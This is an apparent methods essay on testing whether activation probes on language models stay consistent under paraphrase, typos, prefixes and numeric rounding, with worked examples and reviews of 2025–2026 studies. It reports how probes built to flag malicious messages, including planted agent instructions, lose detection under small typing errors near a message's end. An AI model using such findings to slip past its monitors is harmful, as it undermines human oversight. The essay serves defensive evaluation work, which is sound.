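Accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be. With only two possible verdicts, an item that flips has at least one wrong verdict. If the accuracy is A, each item has K(1 − A) wrong verdicts on average, so the flip rate cannot exceed

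min(1, K(1 − A))

In the example this cap is 3 × 1/6 = 50%, so the probe's flip rate is the highest possible at its accuracy. If both errors had been on item B, the accuracy would be the same but the flip rate would be 25%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies how language models respond to reordered multiple-choice options, divides each flip rate by a cap of this form. This makes flip rates comparable between settings with different accuracies.

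### Ways of counting flips

"Flip rate" has several meanings in the literature. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They define a flip as a question for which at least one paraphrase gets a different answer from the original. Counting all pairs of wordings that disagree is another option, and it requires no original. A third is to count single paraphrases whose verdict differs from the original's. With wording 1 as the original, the example gives these values:

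| Definition | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one changed verdict | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Pairs of wordings that disagree | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Paraphrases that disagree with the original | 2 of 8 | 25% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared their definition with the pairwise one on 500 questions and found a correlation of 0.94 and the same ranking of models. The two definitions still give different absolute numbers, and the share of items with any change also grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, 14% of items would flip with three paraphrases and 40% with ten. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that language models also kept giving more distinct answers to a question as the researchers added paraphrases. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of paraphrases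 are therefore comparable only if they are calculated per pair or per paraphrase.

A separate problem arises when the probe rarely gives one of the verdicts. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of messages in their original wording and 1% after rewording, but not one message is in both groups. Only 2% of verdicts change, although the monitor's flags are completely inconsistent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

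κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The two sets of flags agree on 98% of messages, but two unrelated sets would agree on 98.02% by chance, so kappa is about −0.01, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

The direction of the flips matters too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports two conditional rates: how often an answer that was right on the original question becomes wrong under paraphrase, and how often a wrong one becomes right. If the two changes occur equally often, accuracy stays the same even if many verdicts change.

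### Item, wording and the interaction between them

Each score can be written as a sum of four terms:

x(i, t) = overall mean + item part(i) + wording part(t) + interaction(i, t)

The item part is how far the item's own mean lies from the overall mean. The wording part is the shift that a wording gives to every item alike. The interaction is whatever remains, the extra movement of one item under one wording. In the example the three wordings have average scores of 0.175, −0.15 and 0.175, so wording 2 pushes all scores down a little. The variation in the twelve scores divides up as follows:

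| Part | Share of variation | Measures that respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 97% | ICC, which it raises |
| Wording | 1% | Within-item deviation, flip rate, one-way ICC |
| Interaction | 2% | All of these, and AUROC within each wording |

Moving the threshold for each wording removes the wording part but not the interaction. This is equivalent to subtracting each wording's shift from the scores, which makes all three of B's scores positive. B no longer flips, so its flip was a calibration problem. D still flips, though its wrong verdict now comes in wording 2 instead of wording 3, so recalibrating does not fix it. A shift that applies to every score in a wording doesn't change the AUROC for that wording, so the fall to 0.75 in wording 2, where B scores lower than D, is evidence of an interaction.

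The ICC used above is the one-way version, which treats every change between wordings as disagreement. Other versions separate shifts shared by all items from the remaining disagreement, and the choice of version can change the result greatly. In the earlier example, where rewording added 5 to all four scores, the one-way estimate is −0.30, while the consistency version, which ignores shared shifts, gives exactly 1. A true share of variance cannot be negative, but the estimate can be when scores vary more within items than between them. A paper that reports an ICC should therefore specify the version used.

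The division of variance into parts comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies it to probe scores that researchers use to compare how aware different models are of being tested. The model accounted for a small share of the variance in those scores. In every model family, the correlation between score and model size was positive or negative depending on how the prompts framed the test. The same calculation applies to a paraphrase test, where the thing being measured is an item instead of a whole model.

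The example's ICC is so high because A and C lie far apart and contribute nearly all the variance. The same scores for B and D alone give an ICC of 0.29. The ICC therefore depends on which items the researcher includes, and a dataset full of easy items can make a probe look consistent.

A 2026 study shows how researchers use ICC over paraphrases in practice. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined automated interpretability, in which one language model writes a description of a feature (a pattern inside another model's activations) and a second model scores how well that description fits. They reworded the descriptions and computed a two-way ICC, with the features as items. They did this for four scoring methods and for features from two models:

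| Scoring method | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predict the feature's activation on each token | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection: pick out the texts that activate it | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Purity: check that only the described concept activates it | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing: check marked tokens within a text | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Van der Ben and colleagues treat ICC values of 0.75 or above as good and values below 0.50 as poor. They conclude that fuzzing, with an ICC of 0.24 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.50), responds to surface wording. That is plausible, but the ICC could also be low because most features had similar fuzzing scores, or because the scoring model was noisy on identical descriptions. They describe their measure as one of reliability, not validity, since a stable score may still be a bad measure of interpretability.

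### A perfectly consistent probe can be useless

A probe that gives every statement the same score is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but useless. A probe that detects only a statement's topic is a less obvious case of the same problem. For example, it might score statements about European cities 1 and all others −1, in a dataset where half the true statements and half the false ones are about Europe.

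| Probe | Mean accuracy | All-wordings accuracy | Flip rate | One-way ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-item example | 83% | 50% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Always scores 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Undefined (0/0) |
| Reads the topic | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

The constant probe has no variance between items, so its ICC is zero divided by zero, and this undefined result at least alerts the researcher to a problem. The topic probe gets a perfect score on every consistency measure, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. All-wordings accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from the four-item probe, since both score 50%. Only by also checking mean accuracy can the researcher see that the four-item probe often gives the right answer while the topic probe performs at chance.

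The cap above means a highly accurate probe can flip only a small share of items. For example, a probe that is 99% accurate over five wordings can flip at most 5% of items.

The item part consists of variation between the averages of the true and false items and variation among items with the same label. In the four-item example, these account for 60% and 37% of the total variation. For the topic probe, the label accounts for none of it. A large item part that barely follows the label suggests that the probe consistently measures something other than its target.

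*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes a score as a response to a text's meaning plus a response to its form, where the form term never exceeds ε. Paraphrasing changes the form and keeps the meaning, so the damage from paraphrasing gives an estimate of ε, and any effect much larger than ε must come from meaning. This argument works for the topic probe too, but "meaning" includes a statement's topic, difficulty and names as well as its truth. The estimate of ε also covers only the kinds of rewording the researchers tried.

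Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each chest X-ray with a blank grey image and checked how often two MedGemma models gave the same answer. On questions about whether a condition was present, the larger model changed its answer on 9.4% of questions when they were reworded, and kept its answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. For the smaller model, the figures were 18.2% and 66.4%. Some of the larger model's consistency may therefore come from answering without using the image.

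The evidence is limited, because a third model flipped the most (28.1%) but also kept more of its answers without the image (71.2%) than the smaller MedGemma did. On the wider set of questions from the same hospital, the larger MedGemma flipped more often than the smaller one (10.6% against 6.7%). The control is still a good one, and a researcher can do something similar with probes by changing the fact but keeping the wording, such as replacing "France" with "Spain", and checking that the score changes.

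### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

A consistency test counts any changed verdict as a probe error, even when the paraphrase changed the correct label. If 5% of paraphrases accidentally reverse the label and each item has four paraphrases, a perfect probe would appear to flip on about 19% of items.

A paraphrase should be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. Rewording "Paris is in France" as "Paris is the largest city in France" keeps the label the same, but the same rewording makes a true statement about Lyon false. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) applies a practical version of this test to claims about scientific figures by asking annotators to imagine any possible evidence and judge whether it could support one version but not the other. A change of tone passes, but changing "20% better" to "25% better" fails.

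People, fixed rules or a language model can judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used a rule-based script to screen pairs of survey questions. The script removed pairs in which the rewording changed the scope or strength of the question, such as "everyone" in place of "citizens" or "necessary" in place of "should", and kept 89 of 108. The researchers chose the exclusions before they had any model results, and also scored all 108 pairs to check how much the screen mattered. They note that the screen does not replace independent human ratings.

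Sadanandan and Behzadan used language models, which scale to many more texts. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged to have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases of 26,850 questions. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the rewrites that used negation, many of which would otherwise have counted as flips. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). Both judges might accept the same subtle change of meaning, so a human check of a random sample is still worthwhile.

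The judge should not see the probe's scores, since rejecting the paraphrases that cause flips would make any probe look consistent. The paraphrases also have to differ enough to test the probe. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* notes that if adding paraphrases never produces new answers, the rewordings may be trivial, or the model may be too rigid to respond to them. A strict filter can favour trivial rewordings, so it is useful to report results for both the filtered and the full set.

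### A paraphrase test that changes only the prefix

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is about a widely readable truth signal, and its paraphrase control illustrates how weak rewording can make a probe look robust. The researchers took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and put every answer in five variants: the original alone, and the original preceded by "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,". They ran the 8,170 texts through Qwen2-7B and examined the layer 20 activations in a subspace of a few directions. The variance between answers was 4,223.64, which is 17.4 times the variance of 242.80 across the five variants of an answer.

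Cho and colleagues conclude that paraphrase style contributes only 5.4% of the variance and that the high ratio rules out style as an explanation for their probe's success. Their test does not support such a strong conclusion. All five variants contain the same answer word for word, so they share its vocabulary, sentence structure and last token, which is the token the probe reads. Adding a prefix, as in "Simply put, the city of Paris is in France", tests much less than rewording the sentence as "Paris is a French city". If the probe responded to the typical phrasing of incorrect answers, adding prefixes would not remove that cue.

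The choice of subspace also favours a high ratio. Cho and colleagues found it with partial least squares, which picks the directions whose values vary most closely with the labels. Differences between correct and incorrect answers are therefore large in this subspace by design, while directions in which a prefix moves the activations may be missing from it. Variation in those missing directions arguably doesn't matter, since a probe also reads only a direction chosen with labels, but a fair test would then fit the subspace on some questions and compare the variances on others. Cho and colleagues describe comparing the variances over all 817 questions together and mention no such split.

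The size of wording's share is uncertain as well. Cho and colleagues call 17.4 an F-ratio. In a standard analysis of variance, the top half of an F-ratio already contains the between-item variance multiplied by the number of variants, and the ICC is

ICC = (F − 1) / (F + K − 1)

With F = 17.4 and K = 5, this gives an ICC of 0.77, so 23% of the variance would lie within answers. If the two published numbers are plain variances instead, the ICC is about 0.95 and the 5.4% is right. Both readings are compatible with good consistency across prefixes, but the paper uses the within-answer share to dismiss style, and 23% is about four times 5.4%.

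A probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on prefixed answers to new questions, only slightly below the paper's 0.94 for new questions in their original form. This is better evidence that the prefixes have little effect on the probe's performance, but it doesn't show how the probe handles genuine paraphrases.

### Typing errors near the end of a message

Typos are a harsher test than prefixes, although they keep the content and nearly all the words. *Latent Undertow* used them to test probes that detect malicious messages, such as requests for help with phishing. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the main probe is linear and reads only the last token of the user's message. They were trained on 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, all with clean spelling.

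For the main test the researchers combined up to five small errors near the end of each message, on average 3.3 changed characters: a question mark replaced by a full stop, a wrong neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, a misplaced capital, and a final full stop added or removed. They describe this bundle as a stress test, and do not claim that it matches how often real users make such errors. The results for the linear probe were:

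| | AUROC | Malicious messages caught when 1% of benign ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.998 | 97.4% |
| Typing errors | 0.993 | 85.4% |

The AUROC barely changes, but the share of malicious messages that the probe misses rises from 2.6% to 14.6%, so the verdict changed for at least 12% of the malicious messages. Recalibration cannot repair this loss, because the researchers had already reset the cutoff for the altered text so that the probe again flagged 1% of benign messages.

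The median malicious message's score hardly changed, but 5% of malicious messages lost 0.49 or more, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The per-item changes show this unevenness, while an average would be misleading.

A typo mainly changes the activations near it. A single wrong key rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, compared with about 35 degrees between the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts. The effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end moves the final activation by only 4.7 degrees, while replacing a closing question mark with a slash moves it by 26.4 degrees. A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along the probe's direction w, so the angle limits how far the score can move but does not determine it.

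The researchers therefore compared probes that read more than one token. They also tried a second kind of damage, a wrong key in every second word, which spreads the errors through the whole message. The table gives the change in the share of malicious messages caught, in percentage points:

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
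| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention probe, learns which tokens to weight | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, takes the highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A small neural network that reads only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier did not help. Reading more tokens eliminates the drop caused by errors in one place. When errors occur throughout the message, performance depends on how the probe combines the tokens, and a plain average over a neural network's outputs does worst.

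These results come from familiar datasets. The researchers also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on every probe. The table below reports accuracy on all 29 datasets at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The other columns are averages over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign messages, with the cutoff reset for each dataset and each type of error.

| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC | Caught, clean | Caught, errors near the end | Caught, errors in every second word |
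|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 77.5% | 0.814 | 38.9% | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 80.0% | 0.863 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Neural network | 79.8% | 0.844 | 40.6% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Attention | 81.0% | 0.918 | 46.3% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| MultiMax | 82.1% | 0.879 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 38.1% |

An unfamiliar dataset hurts the linear probe far more than typing errors do. On unfamiliar datasets, errors near the end of the text lead to an average loss of 3.5 points instead of 12, but this average understates the harm they can do. The probe lost 11.2 and 8.1 points on two datasets where it caught most attacks in clean text. On two others, it caught under 3% of attacks even in clean text, so its detection rate could hardly fall further. A probe that detects nothing is consistent under rewording, but that consistency is as useless as the constant probe's.

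The linear probe detected every attack in InjecAgent, a set of planted instructions for AI agents, while MultiMax detected 6.6%. All five probes flagged at least 97% of the harmless requests in APIGen-MT, a collection of conversations in which a model uses software tools.

The researchers tested two remedies that keep the linear probe. Adding random typing errors to the training texts raised the share of malicious messages caught under the full bundle from 85.4% to 93.8%. The other remedy appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and reads the activation at the end of it, where the effect of a typo has faded. The model then discards the extra text and answers as usual. This probe caught 98.7% of attacks with errors and 99.3% of those without.

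On unfamiliar datasets, the appended text raised the share of attacks caught in messages without typos from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typos lowered the share caught by 4.5 points with the appended text and by 3.5 points without it, so the near-immunity to typos did not clearly carry over to these datasets.

A paraphrase test is fair to the probe only if the changes keep the message's intent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' responses to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts. It judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%, mostly because of the messages with errors in every second word. These results support the test with errors near the end better than the one with errors throughout.

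### Verdicts that change without any rewording

Some flips occur even when the text is identical. Servers process texts in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Rounding also depends on the number format, since bf16, a common 16-bit format, keeps fewer digits than the 32-bit fp32. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for film-review sentiment and text-message spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and compared each probe's verdicts on the same texts between runs with different batch sizes and formats.

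For probes that read the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size under bf16 flipped 0.14% of verdicts. Under fp16, another 16-bit format with more digits, it flipped 0.018%, and under fp32 it flipped none in 201,960 comparisons. Changes of batch size and format together flipped 0.076% at the prompt, and many more once the model had generated text of its own:

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts flipped | Flipped where the generated text matched | Flipped where it differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
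|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Rounding errors occasionally change which token the model picks, and from then on the two runs contain different text. Under bf16, changing the batch size made the runs diverge in 25% of cases by the 20th token. Where the texts matched, about 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts flipped, so most flips come from the changed text and not directly from rounding. Accuracy understates the number of flips by a factor of two to nine, because nearly as many verdicts moved from negative to positive (6,671 at token 20) as moved the other way (6,813).

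This gives a noise floor for paraphrase tests. With five rewordings of a prompt, rounding of the kind Khatri measured under bf16 would flip at most about 0.7% of items. A flip rate of 10% is therefore a real effect of wording, while a rate of 0.5% might come from rounding alone. The floor is much higher for probes on generated text, unless the researcher feeds the same saved response to the model each time.

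Khatri's tasks are also easy, with accuracies of 91% to 99% on spam and 74% to 87% on sentiment. Probes for subtler properties may have more items close to the threshold and therefore a higher flip rate even on unchanged texts. The simplest way to measure that rate is to score the unchanged texts twice, with the batch sizes and format that the paraphrases will use, and report it beside the paraphrase flip rate without subtracting it.

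## Accuracy against the number of training templates

When rewording changes a probe's predictions, the obvious remedy is to train the probe on more wordings. A template-count curve shows how much this helps by plotting performance on unseen templates against k, the number of templates in the training data. The curve should rise quickly and then flatten, but the flattening doesn't prove that the probe no longer depends on wording. The curve can also mislead if a careless design lets other things change along with k.

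### How to draw a fair curve

Suppose a researcher takes the 200 items about 100 cities from the crossed test, writes each one in 48 templates, and wants to plot accuracy for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 training templates.

1. Set 16 templates aside for testing and keep the same 16 for every value of k. The other 32 form the training pool.
2. Set 20 cities aside for testing as well, which leaves 80 cities, or 160 items, for training.
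3. Draw random sets of k templates from the pool. For k = 1 there are only 32 sets, so use them all. Draw 50 sets for each larger k.
4. For each set, deal the 80 cities out evenly among the k templates, with both claims about a city in the same template. Every training set then contains each of the 160 items exactly once.
5. Train a probe on each set and compute its AUROC on the 40 held-out items, separately for each of the 16 test templates.
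6. Repeat with a different group of 20 cities held out until every city has had its turn.
7. Plot the mean AUROC, the AUROC on the worst test template, and the spread between the random sets.

This takes 1,160 fits, or about 20 minutes at one second each.

Step 4 keeps the total number of training texts at 160 for every k. If all 160 items were written in every training template, the probe at k = 16 would train on 2,560 texts and the probe at k = 1 on 160, so a rise in the curve could come from either the extra texts or the extra templates.

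The random draws in step 3 matter because templates differ in quality. If the templates always go in the same order and the third happens to be bad, the curve dips at k = 3 because of that template rather than the number of templates. The pool should also be much larger than the largest k. A pool of 16 contains only one set of size 16, so the spread at k = 16 would be zero whatever the probe did. Even with a pool of 32, two sets of 16 share eight templates on average, which makes the spread roughly 30% smaller than it would be with independent sets.

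The worst-template line needs care too, because noise pulls it down. Suppose the probe's true AUROC is 0.85 on all 16 test templates. With 20 true and 20 false items per template, each measured value has a standard error of about 0.06. If the errors were independent, the worst of the 16 would measure about 0.74 on average. Averaging over the five groups of cities reduces the standard error to 0.03 and raises the expected worst value to about 0.80. The real bias is smaller because every template uses the same items, which makes the errors partly shared. Changing the number of test templates partway along the curve would move the worst-template line even if the probe's accuracy stayed the same, because the worst of 16 is usually lower than the worst of eight.

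Fixing the layer and the penalty beforehand saves computation in the crossed test, and here it also keeps the comparison across values of k fair. At k = 1 there is no second training template to hold out for tuning, and tuning only at larger k would give those probes an advantage beyond their extra training templates.

Two reference lines make the curve easier to read. One is the AUROC on new items in the training templates. The other is the AUROC of a probe trained on the test templates, which shows how well any linear probe could do on those templates.

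### A toy model of diminishing returns

A small invented model explains the shape of the curve. Its numbers describe no real probe.

In a simple model, the average activation of the true items in template t minus the average activation of the false ones is d + b_t. The vector d is the real signal, which is the same in every template, and b_t is a difference between the classes that occurs only in template t. The b_t all have the same length and are orthogonal to d and to one another. Within each class, activations scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s in every direction.

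Given plenty of texts, a difference-of-means probe trained on k templates has the direction

w = d + (b₁ + … + b_k) / k

Because the b vectors are at right angles, averaging k of them shrinks their combined squared length by a factor of k:

|w|² = |d|² + |b|² / k

In an unseen template u, the two classes differ by d + b_u. The vector b_u is at right angles to everything in w, so the gap between the average scores of the two classes is w · (d + b_u) = |d|². Scores within a class have a standard deviation of s|w|. Dividing the gap by this spread gives the probe's sensitivity, the quantity called d′ in the discussion of angles between probes:

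sensitivity = (|d| / s) / √(1 + r/k), where r = |b|² / |d|²

The AUROC is Φ(sensitivity/√2), as before. Take |d|/s = 3 and r = 8, so the template-specific part is almost three times as long as the real signal.

| Training templates (k) | r/k | AUROC, unseen templates | AUROC, training templates with new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.76 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
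| 8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.98 | 0.983 |

Returns diminish because going from 1 template to 2 removes four units from the sum under the square root, while going from 8 to 16 removes only half a unit. The ratio r sets the scale, since the squared sensitivity reaches half its maximum when k equals r. With r = 1, a single template would give 0.93.

AUROC on the training templates (last column) falls as AUROC on held-out templates rises. A probe trained on one template uses both d and b₁, which both help on that template, so its AUROC there is about 1.00. With more training templates, the probe relies less on each b, so a small loss on familiar templates as k grows is not a concern. The two columns meet at the ceiling.

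The formula can also be turned into a straight line:

1 / sensitivity² = (s/|d|)² × (1 + r/k)

Plotting the left side against 1/k gives a line whose value at 1/k = 0 is the ceiling. In the example, the values are 1, 0.56 and 0.33 for k = 1, 2 and 4, and the line reaches 0.11 at 1/k = 0, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 3. A researcher with only a few templates could in principle estimate the ceiling this way. Points that bend away from the line would be a sign that the assumptions fail.

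The model assumes a difference-of-means probe, but logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights gives nearly the same direction when the classes are balanced. With a weak penalty, the two directions can differ considerably.

### The extra texts can imitate the effect of extra templates

The same model shows how much the number of texts can matter. With N training texts, half of each label, the two averages still contain some noise. This adds a term to the formula:

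sensitivity = (|d| / s) / √(1 + r/k + e/N), where e = 4D(s/|d|)²

Here D is the number of dimensions in which activations vary. If N stays fixed, the extra term is the same for every k and lowers the whole curve. If N grows in proportion to k, the extra term shrinks at the same rate as r/k, so the two terms can't be distinguished from the curve.

Suppose wording has no effect, so r = 0, and let D = 4,096. A probe trained on 160 texts from one template would have an AUROC of 0.73, and one trained on 2,560 texts from 16 templates would have 0.95. The curve would look as if the probe had learned to ignore wording, but the whole gain would come from the extra training texts. The effect of the extra texts should be smaller in practice, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions and 16 rewordings of one item are not 16 independent texts. Fixing N avoids having to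 guess how large that effect is.

### The worst template gains most

In the basic model every unseen template gets the same AUROC, because all the b vectors are exactly orthogonal. In practice a new template's b_u will overlap a little with the training templates, which can help or hurt the probe. If b_u points in a random direction within a 50-dimensional space, its typical overlap with w is 8/√(50k) times |d|². Fifty dimensions is plausible because Ying and colleagues found effective dimensionalities below 100. The table gives the AUROC for new templates one standard deviation below and above the average overlap.

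| k | Unlucky template | Lucky template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

From k = 1 to k = 16, the lucky template gains 0.06 in accuracy and the unlucky one gains 0.43. A plot of the mean alone would hide most of this difference. A probe trained on a single template can therefore look excellent on one new template and useless on another, so testing it on only one or two held-out templates is weak evidence of how well it generalizes.

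### When all the templates share a cue

Now add a shared confound c, a difference between the classes that is the same in every template of a family. In the research on evaluation awareness, the multiple-choice layout of the test questions played this role. The classes differ by d + c + b_t in template t, and c is at right angles to the rest. Averaging over more templates shrinks the b part of w but leaves c untouched:

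w = d + c + (b₁ + … + b_k) / k

Let |c|² = 8|d|², so the shared cue is as strong as each template's own cue. The researcher can test the probe on new templates from the same family, which still contain c, or on templates from a family without c.

| k | AUROC, new templates of the same family | AUROC, a family without c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
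| 16 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The curve is flat and nearly perfect from the start on the same family, and nearly flat at a much lower level on the other family. Even with unlimited templates that share c, the AUROC outside the family is only 0.76, the same as with a single template in the first model. If the other family contains the cue with its sign reversed, as after a format transplant, the sensitivity approaches −7 and the AUROC is practically zero.

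A plateau therefore shows only that more templates from the same family would not help much. It doesn't show how well the probe would do on another kind of template, and neither does the plateau's height, since the probe with the shared confound plateaus higher.

Comparing the templates' difference vectors with one another doesn't reveal the problem. In the first model, the cosine between the class differences of any two templates is 1/(1 + r), or 0.11. With the shared confound it is 9/17, or 0.53, and most of that agreement comes from the confound. Someone who saw 0.53 and didn't know about c would wrongly conclude that r is about 0.9 and that two or three templates are enough.

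What helps is more families. Suppose each family f has its own shared cue c_f, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. A probe trained on k templates spread evenly over F families has, on a template from a new family,

sensitivity = (|d| / s) / √(1 + 8/F + 8/k)

The number of families enters the formula in the same way as the number of templates. With 16 training templates, the AUROC on a new family depends strongly on how the researcher distributes them:

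| Families (F) | Templates per family | AUROC on a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.93 |

Two templates from two different families give 0.76, slightly more than 16 templates from one family. A researcher planning another dozen rewordings of the same bare statement would do better to write a few templates in other formats. The formula has the same weakness at the level of families, though, because adding families does not remove a cue they all share, for instance if the false claims in every format name obscure countries.

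The researcher can draw a second curve by testing the same trained probes on a family of templates absent from the training pool. A measure of distance such as the cross-template matrix can be used to identify the families. If the second curve levels off far below the first, the researcher can check the matrix's diagonal values for the second family to see whether the property is harder to read there. If it is not, the probes more likely rely on a cue shared by the training templates.

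### Truth probes trained on up to 41 datasets

A limited search of preprints found no published curve showing how a frozen probe's performance changes with the number of training templates. The nearest result comes from Liu and colleagues, whose truth probe did badly on other datasets when they trained it on TruthfulQA alone. They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They used eight datasets from three of the tasks (short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion) only for testing, and the other 41 were available for training.

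They added training tasks step by step until they had all 14, and average accuracy on the eight test datasets generally rose along the way. The two ends of that range, for Llama-2-7B-chat, were:

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight test datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 training datasets | Eight test datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |
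| All datasets, including the test dataset's own training split | Eight test datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The large gain of 15 to 20 points is unlikely to come from the volume of data, since the probes did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Liu and colleagues also limited the number of attention heads each dataset could contribute to the probe's input, so that the probe would not simply grow as they added datasets. The gain therefore seems to come from diversity of some kind.

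The mass-mean results match the toy model's prediction for a difference of means. With one training dataset, accuracy is 26 points higher on seen datasets than on unseen ones, and with all the training datasets the gap is about one point. The two gaps are only loosely comparable, because the seen data is TruthfulQA in the first case and the eight test datasets in the second. Logistic regression still had a ten-point gap, so it continued to benefit from features specific to the datasets it had seen.

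This curve is plotted against the number of datasets, however, so it shows little about the effect of wording. Liu and colleagues used one template for each dataset, so adding a dataset changed the subjects and the task, and usually the template as well. TruthfulQA, HotpotQA, an arithmetic set and two sets of long answers all use the layout "Question: … Answer: …", so the number of distinct templates grew more slowly than the number of datasets. Three of the eight test datasets also use that layout, so if a probe trained on TruthfulQA fails on those three, a new template cannot be the reason.

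Most of the training templates and most of the test templates place "Answer:" before the text to be judged, so the rise in accuracy is also limited evidence about other formats. By the same reasoning as in the toy model, a probe could score 70% on new datasets of this kind and much lower on chat messages.

GPT-4's writing style is another possible confound shared by the training and test data. In four of the eight test datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers or summaries, while the correct ones came from the original dataset. The same is true of SQuAD and HotpotQA in the training data. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing rather than falsehood, but the results give this idea little support. The logistic-regression probe trained on the 41 datasets averaged 70.0% on the four test datasets with GPT-4's false answers and 68.5% on the other four, and the mass-mean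 probe averaged 69.4% and 71.5%. The cue may matter more when the probe has been trained on examples from the test dataset itself. On the XSum news summaries, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2% once the training data included some of them.

Liu and colleagues also do not describe repeated random draws of tasks, so we cannot tell how much the curve depends on the order in which they added the tasks.

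### Fine-tuning on one to six templates per dataset

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh's master's thesis, reports scores for different numbers of training templates, but for fine-tuning whole models, not training probes. Sadrieh fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B on dozens of datasets, using the first one, two or three templates of each. Two more runs used larger sets, averaging 5.3 and 6.3 templates per dataset. The main score is Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's output in the right order.

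On 11 unseen datasets, each with its own templates, more training templates generally raised both the mean score and the score on the worst template. They also reduced how much scores on individual examples varied with the wording, among examples the model could solve under at least one template. The exception was Llama, which did better with two templates than with three. Sadrieh suggests that the second template was probably very good and the third poor, and the results of training on each alone supported this. Adding templates in a fixed order can produce such a dip. Averaging over random sets of templates would show whether three are worse than two in general.

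The choice of training template also had a large effect elsewhere in the thesis. On Qwen3-8B, mean scores differed by 8.4 points between training on the first template of each dataset and training on the third. Sadrieh also picked the best and worst single template for each dataset after seeing the scores. The best template was the same for the two small models on only about 30% of the datasets, and the worst was the same on about 43%. Training on the "best" templates did not reliably help, and no single-template choice matched training on all of them.

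The clearest flattening appears on the validation data, where scores rose with every added template, but by less each time. Sadrieh concludes that most of the benefit comes from the first few extra formulations. But the validation texts reuse the training templates, so a model trained on one template per dataset had seen about a fifth of the test wordings, and a model trained on the full set had seen all of them. The curve could flatten because fewer test wordings were left unseen as templates were added. In the toy model, this would be a weighted average of the two AUROC columns, with the weight moving from "unseen" to "training" as k grows.

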